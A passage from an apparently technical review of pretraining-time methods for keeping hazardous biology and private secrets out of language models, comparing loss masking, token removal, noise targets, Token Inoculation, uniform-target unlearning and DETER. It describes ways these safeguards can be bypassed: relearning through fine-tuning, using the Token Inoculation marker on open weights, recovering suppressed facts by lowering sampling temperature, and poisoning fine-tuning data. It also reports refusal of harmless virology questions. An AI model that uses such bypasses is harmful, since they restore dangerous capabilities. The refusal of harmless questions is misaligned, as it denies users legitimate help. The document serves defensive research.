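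The facts about the authors were in unmasked text, though, and a good filter for hazardous biology would mask the dangerous facts along with the names. The result matters when the filter misses something. If it flags a pathogen's name everywhere but overlooks a sentence on how to keep the organism alive in storage, a model trained with loss masking can still connect that sentence to the name. Token removal hides the name, so the model has nothing specific to connect the sentence to. This may partly explain why Rathi and Radford's models needed about four times as much medical text to relearn medicine after token removal as after loss masking.

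Wang and colleagues did not test relearning or jailbreaks. They suggest applying SLUNG from the start of pretraining to study its effect on jailbreaks.

### Masked secrets

Invented secrets allow a cleaner test of what stays in the weights, because a model can't have learned them anywhere else. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on Enron emails. They put the same made-up signature, with an address and a telephone number, into 100 of the emails. Given the first words of the signature, the normally trained model completed it in all 100 attempts. Given an empty prompt, it wrote out the signature 47% of the time. The model trained with the signature masked never produced it in either test.

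This is good evidence that masking prevents recitation, but weak evidence about context leakage, because a signature normally comes at the end of an email and no later targets depend on it.

Kosireddy and Lucas's other test does include training targets after the masked text. They inserted a meaningless three-word phrase into the middle of 100 emails and added a sentence at the end of each saying the email had been modified. The pair works as a hidden watermark because a model's owner can prompt it with the phrase and check whether the sentence appears. They masked only the phrase. The masked model never produced the phrase unprompted, while the normal model did so in 6% of samples. When the prompt contained the phrase, the masked model produced the watermark sentence 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the normal model. Kosireddy and Lucas say the higher rate may be an accident of small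 samples and training settings. Even if the two rates were equal, the masked model had still learned to produce the sentence after the phrase, which a developer would have missed by checking only whether it could recite the phrase.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. The summaries contained people's names, but the plans that the models learned to write did not. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a summary, plus the name's first letter, and counted correct completions.

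Correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it for Llama 3.2 1B, but fell from 83 to 48 for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The 1B model's correct completions covered only 15 different names both times. Repeating its training with different random seeds gave an average of 46 correct completions, with a standard deviation of 26. The 25 correct completions before fine-tuning show that a model can guess some names from an initial and a little context. Without the initial, the 1B model got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. The fine-tuned model did generally give the true names a higher probability, which Szep and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. Some of that increase could come from learning the style of German hospital letters, where a surname is likely to follow certain words.

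### Copying instead of remembering

*Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026, helps to explain why a model may read a secret many times and store so little of it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples containing canaries, which are made-up secrets inserted to test memorisation. In one task, the input is a rough draft of an email and the target is a polished version that ends with a four-digit code. The loss covers only the polished version, so the draft is masked text that the model can read. In some runs the draft also contained the code, and in others it had a placeholder there. Afterwards, the researchers hid the code in every draft and measured how highly the model ranked the right code among all the possible ones:

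exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

N is the number of candidate codes and r is the rank of the correct one. With 10,000 candidates, a correct code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3. If a model has learned nothing about the code, the correct one is equally likely to rank in the top or bottom half of the list, so the median exposure is 1.

The researchers repeated the test on more practical tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b learned to sort bank customers' questions, with a reference number as the canary. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, learned to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. Its test used longer codes and 20,000 candidates.

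| Model | Code visible in the training input | Code hidden in the training input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.3, the maximum, by 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.4 after 128 appearances | 14.3, the maximum, by 4 appearances |

When the code was visible, the models learned to copy it. When the researchers put a different code in the input, gpt-oss-20b reproduced the new code every time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91% of the time. Copying brings the loss on the code close to zero, which leaves almost no error to train the weights to store it. When the input had only a placeholder, the model could lower its loss only by linking the code to the name and the message around it. Codes written in binary, which a model must decode before using, mostly gave results between those for visible codes and placeholders.

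In every run the code was also in the target, so the study never tested a secret that appears only in masked text, but it gives indirect evidence that models would store little of one. The models had to produce the visible codes dozens of times and still stored almost nothing of them, so they would probably store even less of a code they only read.

The results also suggest a weakness of token removal when a filter misses a repeated detail. Suppose a document states a dangerous quantity twice and the filter catches only the first mention. With loss masking, the model can copy the second mention from the first, so training does little to make it memorize the quantity. With token removal, the first mention is blank, so the model has to learn to predict the quantity from the surrounding words, as it did with the hidden codes. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not study filters, and it remains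 an open question whether this happens in pretraining. It would matter most for short, exact details that documents repeat.

Failure to recover a secret is weak evidence of safety, because exposure depends on much more than the number of repetitions. With gpt-oss-20b and a constant learning rate, eight appearances of a hidden code gave a median exposure of 3.7 if they came early in training and 13.3 if they came late. When the learning rate shrank during training, early appearances gave the higher exposure. Adding other canaries that appeared more often also raised the exposure of the unchanged canaries.

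Some fine-tuning runs don't mask the user's side of a conversation. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) computes the loss on both users' questions and responses in its main experiments, and on responses alone in a secondary test. In the main experiments, one model would repeat 2.4% of other users' questions almost word for word, which rose to 8.8% when an attacker contributed 50 poisoned examples. Those examples put a question where the response belongs, so computing the loss on responses alone would still train the model on that question.

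### From secrets to knowledge

A model that can't recite a masked passage may still have learned something useful from it. A four-digit code is an extreme case, because nothing else in the text depends on it except its own repetition. A fact about a toxin, by contrast, bears on later sentences that describe the symptoms, compare the toxin with others or explain why an experiment failed. A model that predicts those sentences better after reading the fact has learned something about how the toxin behaves, even if it can't reproduce the original sentence. Recitation tests therefore probably understate context leakage for knowledge.

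Fine-tuning is also a poor guide to pretraining. A model that has finished pretraining can already copy from its context, which kept it from memorising the visible codes. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a model starting from random weights might memorise even visible secrets, because it hasn't yet learned to copy. The repetition differs too. Kosireddy and Lucas used one identical signature 100 times, whereas a pretraining corpus may mention a pathogen in thousands of different passages. Those passages share mostly information about the pathogen, which a model can learn from the unmasked parts.

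Rathi and Radford's loss-masked models are the better evidence here because they were trained with masking from the start of pretraining. Their near-chance exam scores suggest that reading medical text without being trained to predict it taught them little they could use. But they relearned medicine faster than the models trained with token removal, so they had learned something from the masked text, perhaps mainly vocabulary.

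Such remains may not show in a model's output. In *Mechanistic Auditing of Privacy Retention in LLM Summarization*, Begum (2026) had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles and replace a person's name with a placeholder. A linear probe could still recover the name from the models' activations as they wrote the placeholder. Removing the identity information from those activations did not make the models worse at writing the placeholder, so the activations contained the name but the models did not use it for this task. The name was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether masking leaves secrets in the weights. However, the same kind of probe could test for context leakage by checking whether a model that has only seen a term masked has activations that reflect facts about that term. Kosireddy and Lucas list probing as future work.

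### Marking hazardous sentences and keeping them

If reading hazardous text helps a model to recognise it, a developer might leave the knowledge in the model and control when it is used. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose such a method, Token Inoculation, in *Mark, Don't Erase*. It starts from a finished model and has two stages.

In the first stage, the model continues pretraining on 5,000 biology papers from the WMDP collection and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. Lee and colleagues put a special marker token before each hazardous sentence. They identify these sentences by comparing each sentence with two groups, one selected by keywords about manipulating organisms and the other by clinical keywords. This marks about 40% of the sentences in the biology papers. The model trains on the hazardous sentences as usual, and only the marker is excluded from the loss.

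In the second stage, the model is fine-tuned on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the marker placed just before the answer. It also learns to refuse 500 of the same questions when there is no marker. About 7,000 ordinary examples help preserve its general abilities. In use, the company running the model never supplies the marker, so the model should refuse hazardous questions and answer the rest. The idea comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't show it when nobody asks.

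Lee and colleagues compared the method with refusal training that left out the marked answers, and with RMU. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, their main model. The MMLU score averages biology, virology and the subjects outside science and technology, and the last column comes from a separate test with open-ended questions.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Harmless virology questions refused |
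|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0% |

The model kept 93% of its MMLU score, which fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. The results vary across the five models in the study. Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest Qwen model kept only about 78% of their MMLU scores, and Llama still answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions correctly. The 17.9% score is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

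In the open-ended test, the Token Inoculation model refused 88% of the hazardous questions. The RMU model refused almost none and mostly gave wrong answers, but 13.8% of its replies contained details that at least one of three judging models rated as usable, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation. Refusal training alone did best on that measure, at 3.5%, but it refused nearly half of the harmless virology questions. Token Inoculation refused almost a third of them, which is a lot for a method meant to refuse selectively.

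Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about the hazardous subject. To test this, they varied the share of the 2,000 marked answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%, and kept the rest of the fine-tuning the same. They measured how selective each model's refusals were:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

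Across 24 runs, selectivity tended to be higher when the model answered hazardous questions more accurately with the marker present. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together, and 0.68 with longer written answers.

The correlation is moderate and may have another explanation. The researchers controlled how many answers were correct, which is not quite the same as controlling what the model knows. Wrong answers make the training examples inconsistent with one another, which could make a model less able to distinguish questions it should answer from those it should refuse, even if it kept all its knowledge. Every run also started from a model that had learned biology in pretraining, so none shows how a model without that knowledge would refuse.

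The claim and Rathi and Radford's finding that models learned to refuse health questions best after token removal, when they knew the least medicine, can both be right because the two tests require different distinctions. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate health questions from general requests, and unfamiliar words are enough for that. Lee and colleagues' models had to separate hazardous biology from ordinary virology, which use the same words. As Rathi and Radford's probes suggested, a model that finds a whole field equally unfamiliar has little basis for telling its parts apart. Knowing less would therefore help a model refuse a whole subject but make it harder to refuse only part of one. To test this properly, researchers would need to train a filtered model to refuse hazardous biology and then ask it about harmless virology.

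Precise refusals give much less protection when a model's weights are open. Lee and colleagues assume that a company runs the model and controls the marker. A user who types the marker into a question gains nothing, and the refusal rate on hazardous questions rises slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. In training, the marker came at the start of the answer, where a user of the company's service can't write. Anyone with the weights can write there, and could use the marker to elicit the answers the model learned to give after it. They would need no hazardous text or fine-tuning, whereas a model trained with token removal must first be taught the missing material. Lee and colleagues exclude this attacker from their claims and say an open release would need additional defences that act on the weights. Such defences may not combine well with Token Inoculation, which relies on the model still understanding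 hazardous text, because the best-known ones, such as RMU and circuit breaking, scramble the model's activations on that text.

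## Replacing hazardous tokens with noise

A noise target gives the model a random token to predict in place of a hazardous one. Unlike loss masking, this trains the model away from the hazardous token. No published pretraining run appears to have used randomly sampled targets on hazardous text, so the evidence comes from a short derivation, experiments with noise in ordinary text, and unlearning methods that push an already trained model toward random or uniform predictions.

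### The effect on the model's scores

The softmax function converts a model's score for each token i, its logit zᵢ, into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the training target is token y, the loss is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the scores is

∂ℓ/∂z = p − e_y

Here p is the list of all the model's probabilities, and e_y is a one-hot vector with 1 at token y's position and 0 everywhere else. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient.

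| Treatment of a flagged token x | Gradient on the scores | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | p − e_x | Probability 1 on the true token |
| Loss masking | 0 | Wherever training on other text leads |
| Noise target, on average | p − U | Equal probability on every token |

U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. A single random target n produces the gradient p − e_n. Since n is equally likely to be any token, the average of e_n is U.

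Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model gives the true token a probability of 0.60. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, so the score rises. With a noise target, the average gradient is 0.60 − 0.00002, so the score falls on average until the token's probability reaches 1 in 50,000.

### A classifier that misses one occurrence in ten

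Noise targets are less effective when the classifier misses some of the hazardous text. Suppose a fact appears many times in the training text, always after the same words, and the classifier catches 90% of its occurrences. The model still trains on the missed 10% as ordinary text.

With loss masking, the average gradient is 0.1 × (p − e_x). It is a tenth of its usual size but reaches zero at the same place, where the model gives the true token a probability of 1. The classifier has slowed the learning without changing where it ends. With noise targets, the average gradient is

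0.1 × (p − e_x) + 0.9 × (p − U) = p − (0.1 × e_x + 0.9 × U)

This is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/50,000, or just over 0.10, and every other token 0.000018.

| After training to the minimum | Loss masking | Noise targets |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true token | 1 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the true token | 0 | 2.30 |
| Correct when sampling normally | 100% | 10% |
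| Correct when sampling at temperature 0.5 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Correct when taking the most probable token | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the true answer among four options | 100% | 99.9% |

The noise lowers the true token's probability by 90% but leaves it more than 5,500 times as probable as any other token. A user can recover the fact by lowering the sampling temperature, a common setting, to favour the more probable tokens. Judged by its loss alone, the model would seem to have forgotten a good deal, even though its score on a multiple-choice exam would not fall.

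Better recall shrinks the true token's lead but doesn't remove it until recall is almost perfect. Peng and Jin (2025) show in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* that if a corrupted label is equally likely to be any of the n − 1 wrong ones, the labels still carry information about the true ones until the corrupted share reaches (n − 1)/n. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 99.998%.

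The derivation assumes that the scores can move independently, but a real model computes them from shared weights and may never reach the minimum. It also assumes a fresh random target each time, because a model that trains repeatedly on the same document with the same noise could memorise the noise. If a fact appears only 20 times in the corpus, two ordinary examples would remain, and the model might not learn the fact from those under either treatment.

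The assumption most likely to fail is that the missed occurrences look the same as the caught ones, since a real classifier tends to miss the same things repeatedly. In contexts it always misses, the probability of the true token could approach 1, as if the developer had added no noise.

Like loss masking, noise targets leave the true text in the context, so they do nothing to reduce context leakage.

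### The cost to harmless text

Classifiers also flag harmless tokens by mistake. With loss masking, a false alarm wastes a training example. With a noise target, it teaches the model something wrong. If q is the correct distribution over the next token in some harmless context, and the classifier flags a share f of the occurrences at random, training leads to

p = (1 − f) × q + f × U

The loss on harmless text then rises by up to −ln(1 − f), which is 0.01 when f is 1% and 0.11 when f is 10%. Even a small increase can visibly affect generated text. If f were 1% at every position, a 100-token passage sampled at normal temperature would contain at least one random token 63% of the time. Always choosing the most probable token would avoid this.

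False alarms do more harm when they are consistent. If the classifier flags the same harmless phrase every time, noise targets train the model to guess at random there, with a loss of about 10.8. Loss masking does not train the model to guess at random.

Peng and Jin's experiments allow a check on this formula. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text, replacing some of the targets with tokens chosen uniformly from the vocabulary. They lengthened the training so that every model had the same number of correct targets. When half of the targets were random, the loss on clean test text rose by 0.72, from 2.87 to 3.59. According to the formula, spreading half of the probability over random tokens accounts for at most −ln 0.5, or 0.69, of this increase. Nearly all of the increase could therefore come from this spreading, in which case the model learned almost as much from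 the correct targets as it would have without noise.

Peng and Jin explain this resilience by comparing gradients. They found that the gradients from correct examples pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 (1 would mean identical directions). The gradients from corrupted examples had an average similarity of about zero, both with one another and with the correct ones. Over many examples, the gradients from correct examples add up, while those from corrupted examples mostly cancel. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) had already reported that neural networks can learn through almost any amount of label noise if they have enough clean labels.

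That resilience helps developers whose data is messy, but it hinders a developer who wants noise to counteract the hazardous examples that a filter misses. The model would average out the noise targets, as it does bad labels, and still learn the hazardous knowledge.

### Noise to predict and noise to read

A noise target puts noise only in the target role. In their September 2026 study, Yuan and colleagues compared this with putting the same noise only in the context, or in both roles. They trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on nine billion tokens of web text, and set out to replace a tenth of the tokens. In the notation of the context stream c and the target stream y, with x as the true text and x̃ as the corrupted copy, the four conditions were:

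| Condition | Context c | Target y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | x | x |
| Noise in the target only | x | x̃ |
| Noise in the context only | x̃ | x |
| Noise in both | x̃ | x̃ |

Yuan and colleagues tried two kinds of replacement. Random replacements came from anywhere in the vocabulary. Predictable replacements were real words that a small language model ranked between 10th and 50th as continuations of the preceding text. They left out the top nine because these often include the original word or a close variant. A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

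For example, take the sentence "The farmer repaired the fence and let the cows back into the field." A predictable replacement for "fence" might be "tractor", and a random one might be "subpoena".

When the noise served as both context and prediction targets, predictable and random replacements increased the loss on clean held-out text by similar amounts. When the two roles were separated, predictable replacements did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context. For example, learning to predict "tractor" after "repaired the" is less harmful than learning to predict a random word, but "tractor" is more misleading than a random word when it comes before a clause about cows.

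The reversal was consistent across held-out passages. Under predictable replacement, the model with noise in its context did worse than the model with noise in its targets on 95.1% of the 19,531 passages. Under random replacement, the model with noise in its context did better on 99.6% of them. The reversal also held for SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and for further pretraining of Qwen3. At a 10% replacement rate, predictable and random noise differed in loss by 0.06 to 0.09 when used as targets and by 0.04 to 0.07 when used as context. At a 3% rate, the differences shrank to 0.03 for targets and 0.01 for context.

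To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues separately varied how well a replacement fits the words before it and the words after it. Replacements that fit the preceding words better did less damage as targets in every case. As context, they did slightly less damage if they also fit the following words, and more if they didn't.

For a developer choosing noise targets, plausible wrong words should therefore do less harm than random tokens when the classifier flags harmless text. They might also hide a hazardous fact better. If the noise is spread evenly over k wrong tokens and the classifier has recall r, each wrong token ends up with probability r/k and the true one with 1 − r. The true token loses its lead when

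k < r / (1 − r)

With 90% recall, this means fewer than nine alternatives. If the noise always came from the same four wrong words, each would have a probability of 0.225, against 0.10 for the truth. The model would then prefer a falsehood, but a multiple-choice question that omitted those four words would still reveal the true answer. Making a model prefer a falsehood may also be harder in practice, since O'Brien and colleagues' inconsistent false papers failed to misinform their models.

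Yuan and colleagues also tested longer replacements, similar to what a developer would get by having a language model rewrite hazardous passages. They used GPT-2 to replace a tenth of all 32-token stretches with generated text. The most predictable generated text raised the loss on the first original token after the replacement by 9.6, compared with 6.4 for random tokens. But when the noise served as both input and prediction target, training on generated text did less overall damage, at 0.009 to 0.018 depending on the sampling method, than training on random tokens, at 0.025 to 0.028. A developer who overwrites passages completely would therefore do less general damage with fluent text than with random tokens.

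### A mask that didn't help and a flag that did

Yuan and colleagues also gave the training procedure the exact positions of the predictable replacements. Masking the loss at those positions recovered none of the damage. GPT-2 got slightly worse (a recovery of −13%), and SmolLM2 barely changed (−0.3%). Masking stopped the models from learning to predict the wrong words, but those words remained in the input. It also removed about a tenth of the prediction targets.

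The alternative was a reliability flag, a small learned vector added to a token's input representation to mark it as corrupted. The models still trained on every target, including the wrong ones, but could rely less on a flagged word when predicting later ones. The flag reversed 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. Flags at random positions reversed none of it, so the benefit came from marking the corrupted words.

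These percentages measure general damage from corrupted text, not the removal of hazardous knowledge. The difference matters especially for the flag, because training rewards the model for ignoring corrupted words that mislead it. Hazardous words are usually true and help predict what follows, so training would reward the model for using them even if they were flagged. The failure of masking is more relevant to hazardous text because it shows that training can depend heavily on tokens the model never has to predict.

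### Unstable training

Noise targets may also make training unstable. In ordinary training, the gradient on the scores shrinks as the model learns to predict the target. Random targets can't be predicted, so even a model that has learned to give every token equal probability still receives a full-sized gradient, p − e_n, in a new direction each time. These gradients cancel on average, but not completely within a finite batch. In Peng and Jin's experiments, training with the usual batch size failed to converge once there was one random target for every two correct ones. They had to double the batch size at that level and multiply it by twelve when half of the targets were random.

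At Meta, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied the problem at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They added random tokens to clean text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous low for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged, but some runs with noise did.

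Training diverged more often when the noise came from a small set of tokens than when it came from the whole vocabulary, and more often when the researchers inserted noise between the real tokens than when they overwrote them. Whether the noise tokens were common or rare in the clean text hardly mattered. More noise and larger models also raised the risk, and depth mattered much more than width. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its training tokens were noise.

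That figure comes from the most destabilising setting, in which noise drawn from five tokens was inserted into the text. Noise targets may be safer because they would leave the text in the context intact. The result is still a reason for caution about hiding the true answer by drawing noise from a few plausible alternatives. However, using a different small set for each context may not have the same effect as using the same five tokens everywhere.

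Zhang and colleagues also found a way to distinguish divergence caused by noisy data from the more familiar kind caused by a high learning rate. Attention logits are the scores that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Runs with high learning rates diverged in settings where the largest attention logit exceeded about 4,000, while with noisy data the threshold was about 1,800. A developer using noise targets could monitor the largest logit early in training.

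### Random tokens as a regulariser

Noise in the context can also improve a model if the targets stay correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of what a model of that size would normally need. Without noise, its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 on the 16th pass, then rose as the model memorised the text. Replacing 15% of the input tokens at random lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to the 28th pass. Replacing the same share with a mask token helped less, giving a minimum of 3.910.

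The benefit comes from making repeated text look different each time. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where the models didn't train repeatedly on a small text, noise in the context only did damage. The comparison with the mask token suggests that token removal, which also uses a special token, might leave the model better trained on the harmless text if it used a random token instead, at least when text is scarce. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept every original token as a target, whereas a safety filter would also have to mask the loss on the flagged tokens.

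### Uniform targets for finished models

A developer can avoid the variation that comes from sampling random tokens as targets by training the model toward a uniform distribution over all tokens. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used this method for unlearning in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned already trained models to be as uncertain as possible about every token of the material to forget, while continuing ordinary training on related material to keep.

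They chose a uniform prediction as the target partly because imitating a model that never had the material isn't necessarily a good goal. They tested such a model on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, and GPT-4o judged that it made up plausible false answers to 74% of the questions it should have known nothing about. A uniform prediction doesn't favour any particular false answer. Training towards it also has a natural stopping point, whereas gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the true tokens, can continue without limit and ruin the model.

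In their most realistic test, they made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people it knew well. The first column below scores answers about other people, and the second scores forgetting. Both are combined scores from 0 to 1. The last two columns show accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and average accuracy on general tests including TriviaQA.

| Method | Knowledge of other people | Forgetting | Average of five tests | TriviaQA |
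|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 56.6% | 51.1% |
| Uniform targets | 0.49 | 0.93 | 52.9% | 48.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 36.8% | 7.4% |
| Trained refusals | 0.53 | 0.82 | 49.9% | 33.6% |

Models trained on uniform targets forgot the most, and only the refusal method did less damage to general knowledge. That difference was slight, and the refusal method includes an extra loss that protects answers about other people. The main experiments didn't test relearning, which is where unlearning methods usually fail.

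On average, training on random targets minimises KL(U‖p), while Yuan, Pang and colleagues minimise KL(p‖U). Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are, and both are zero only when p is uniform. But KL(p‖U) has a much smaller gradient when the model is already confident. If the true token has a probability of 0.999 and the others share the rest equally, the gradient on that token's score is about 0.018, compared with 0.999 for random targets.

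In pretraining from scratch, the model's predictions start close to uniform and might never become that confident, so the difference could favour the second loss. In the example with 90% recall, the true token would settle at a probability of about 0.017 instead of 0.10. It would still be over 800 times as probable as any other token, so the most probable answer would still be correct.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) proposes flattening only the model's highest scores, since low-scoring tokens rarely affect what it writes. The paper also points out that when a method lowers only the true token's probability, that probability may move to a close synonym, and the model would then give the same hazardous information in slightly different words. A uniform target prevents this by lowering the synonym's probability too.

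### A hazardous word in a harmless question

RMU pushes a model's activations toward a random vector, which can make the model fail on harmless questions that contain a hazardous word. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) replaced one wrong answer option in each of a set of ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the hazardous biology papers used for unlearning. The correct answer was unchanged, and the new option should have been easy to reject.

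In tests on Zephyr-7B, this cut accuracy relative to the original model by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two of its variants, and by an average of 43.3% for unlearning methods based on preference training, which teach the model to disfavour the hazardous answers. Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. After unlearning, certain words disrupt the model's activations wherever they appear.

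*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) traces how the disruption spreads through a question about a "virulence factor". The first token of "virulence", "vir", seems to trigger it, and the activations for all the following tokens are distorted too. A single hazardous word early in a question can therefore disrupt how the model processes the rest.

Dang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a little random noise to the activations the model should reproduce on harmless text. This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances. On average, the added noise recovered 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the RMU family and 51.7% for the preference methods, with little change in forgetting.

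They didn't test uniform or random output targets, which might cause a milder version of the same problem. If noise often follows a pathogen's name in training, the model will learn to spread its probability across the vocabulary after that name, even in a harmless question. But harmless text that follows the name keeps its correct targets. If half of the tokens after the name were noise and the model couldn't tell which, it would put half of its probability on sensible continuations and spread the other half across the vocabulary. The best answer would usually remain the most probable, but sampled text would contain a lot of nonsense. A real model's performance would depend on how well it could recognise the harmless cases.

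### The closest pretraining experiment

Glarou and Jaggi came closest to testing noise targets in pretraining. They trained 113-million-parameter models on web text with the most medical documents removed. After the first 5% of training, they added one extra step in every 50 that used some of the removed documents to push the models' predictions on medical tokens toward a chosen target. They then measured relearning as they had in their test of token removal.

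Two of the targets were based on the uniform distribution. One was Yuan, Pang and colleagues' maximum-entropy loss. The other lowered the true token's probability to 1/V without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Both gave a worse balance between resistance to relearning and general performance than gradient ascent did. The unlearning experiments found the opposite ranking, possibly because ordinary pretraining steps between the extra steps repair the severe damage that gradient ascent does to a finished model.

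A third variant trained the model to imitate an untrained copy of itself, whose predictions should be close to uniform. This added hardly any protection, since relearning took 1.04 times as much medical text as after filtering alone, and general loss was 0.08 higher. Imitating a copy saved after 5% of pretraining, which had learned little beyond common words and phrases, raised the factor to 1.42 with almost the same increase in general loss. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so small differences mean little.

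The poor result fits Rathi and Radford's experiment with RMU, which left the model's medical predictions close to random guessing until a couple of fine-tuning steps restored them. A model trained to give every token equal probability responds to all medical text in the same simple way, so it may be able to unlearn that response for the whole subject at once. An attacker would then only have to teach it the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

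Glarou and Jaggi's experiment differs from a full test of noise targets. Their models trained toward near-uniform predictions in one extra step out of 50, on documents that were otherwise missing from the training text. With noise targets, the hazardous text would stay in the corpus, and every flagged token would have a random target. This would train the model toward near-uniform predictions far more often, but it would also give the model the hazardous text as input throughout training, which document removal prevents.

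## Training against hazardous text during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi compared those near-uniform targets while developing DETER, a method that removes medical documents from the pretraining text and then uses some of them as negative examples. In its main form, DETER's extra training steps only make the true next token of a medical document less probable, without giving the model another target to imitate. Judged by loss on medical papers, at about one billion parameters an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to restore a DETER model's medical ability as to restore that of a model trained with document removal alone. That was still only about two million tokens, and the gain looks much smaller when the models are tested on medical questions.

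### Gradient ascent between ordinary steps

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training gradient with respect to the model's scores, from p − e_x to e_x − p in the notation used for noise targets. Each step therefore lowers the true token's score in proportion to 1 − p_x, where p_x is that token's probability. This push grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.40 at a probability of 60% to 0.99 at 1%. By contrast, the unlikelihood loss that Wang and colleagues used on toxic words pushes less as the token becomes less likely, and noise targets stop pushing on average once the prediction is uniform. Gradient ascent can make the true token much less probable than a random one, which is why it tends to ruin finished models.

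DETER relies on ordinary training to repair the damage as it happens:

1. A classifier ranks web pages by medical content, and Glarou and Jaggi remove the highest-ranked ones until a fifth of all tokens are gone.
2. The most medical of the removed pages, which hold 5% of the original tokens, become the negative examples.
3. The model trains normally on the remaining text. After every 50 ordinary steps it takes one gradient ascent step on the negative examples, with a learning rate five times the ordinary one (three times in the largest model).

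The cutoff for negative examples is stricter than the cutoff for removal because removing a harmless page only wastes some useful text, whereas using it as a negative example trains the model against useful text. About 94% of the pages the stricter cutoff selects are medical, but it selects only half of the medical pages.

The extra suppression steps add about 2% to the computation. They also need a third to a half more memory, because they have their own optimizer state. An optimizer such as AdamW bases each update partly on running averages of past gradients. If the suppression steps and ordinary steps shared these averages, some of the push against medical text would carry over into the ordinary steps, and vice versa.

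Sharing the averages did a lot of harm. In a model with 224 million parameters, it raised the loss on medical papers from PubMed by 25.2 over the unfiltered model, compared with 8.1 for separate averages. Nearly all of that difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the model was easier to restore overall. As with RMU, a high starting loss was a poor guide to how well the model resisted fine-tuning. Sharing also raised the loss on non-medical biology preprints by 54.1, compared with 2.0 for separate averages.

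### Results at one billion parameters

In the main comparison, Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 1.03 billion parameters and attacked each by fine-tuning it on PubMed papers. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. For each model, they used the learning rate they found fastest and averaged the count over three attacks.

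The other columns give losses before the attack, relative to the unfiltered model. For the questions, the prompt leaves out the answer options, and the loss is the average over the tokens of the correct answer.

| Method | Tokens to match, in millions | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document removal | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
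| Token removal | 0.23 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| RMU after document removal | 0.15 | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | 2.09 | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

An increase of 4.09 means the model typically gives each token of the correct answer about a sixtieth of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. Token removal reduces the probability to about a twentieth of the unfiltered model's. DETER therefore suppressed medicine more than token removal did, and it damaged biology less. Each model had only one pretraining run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

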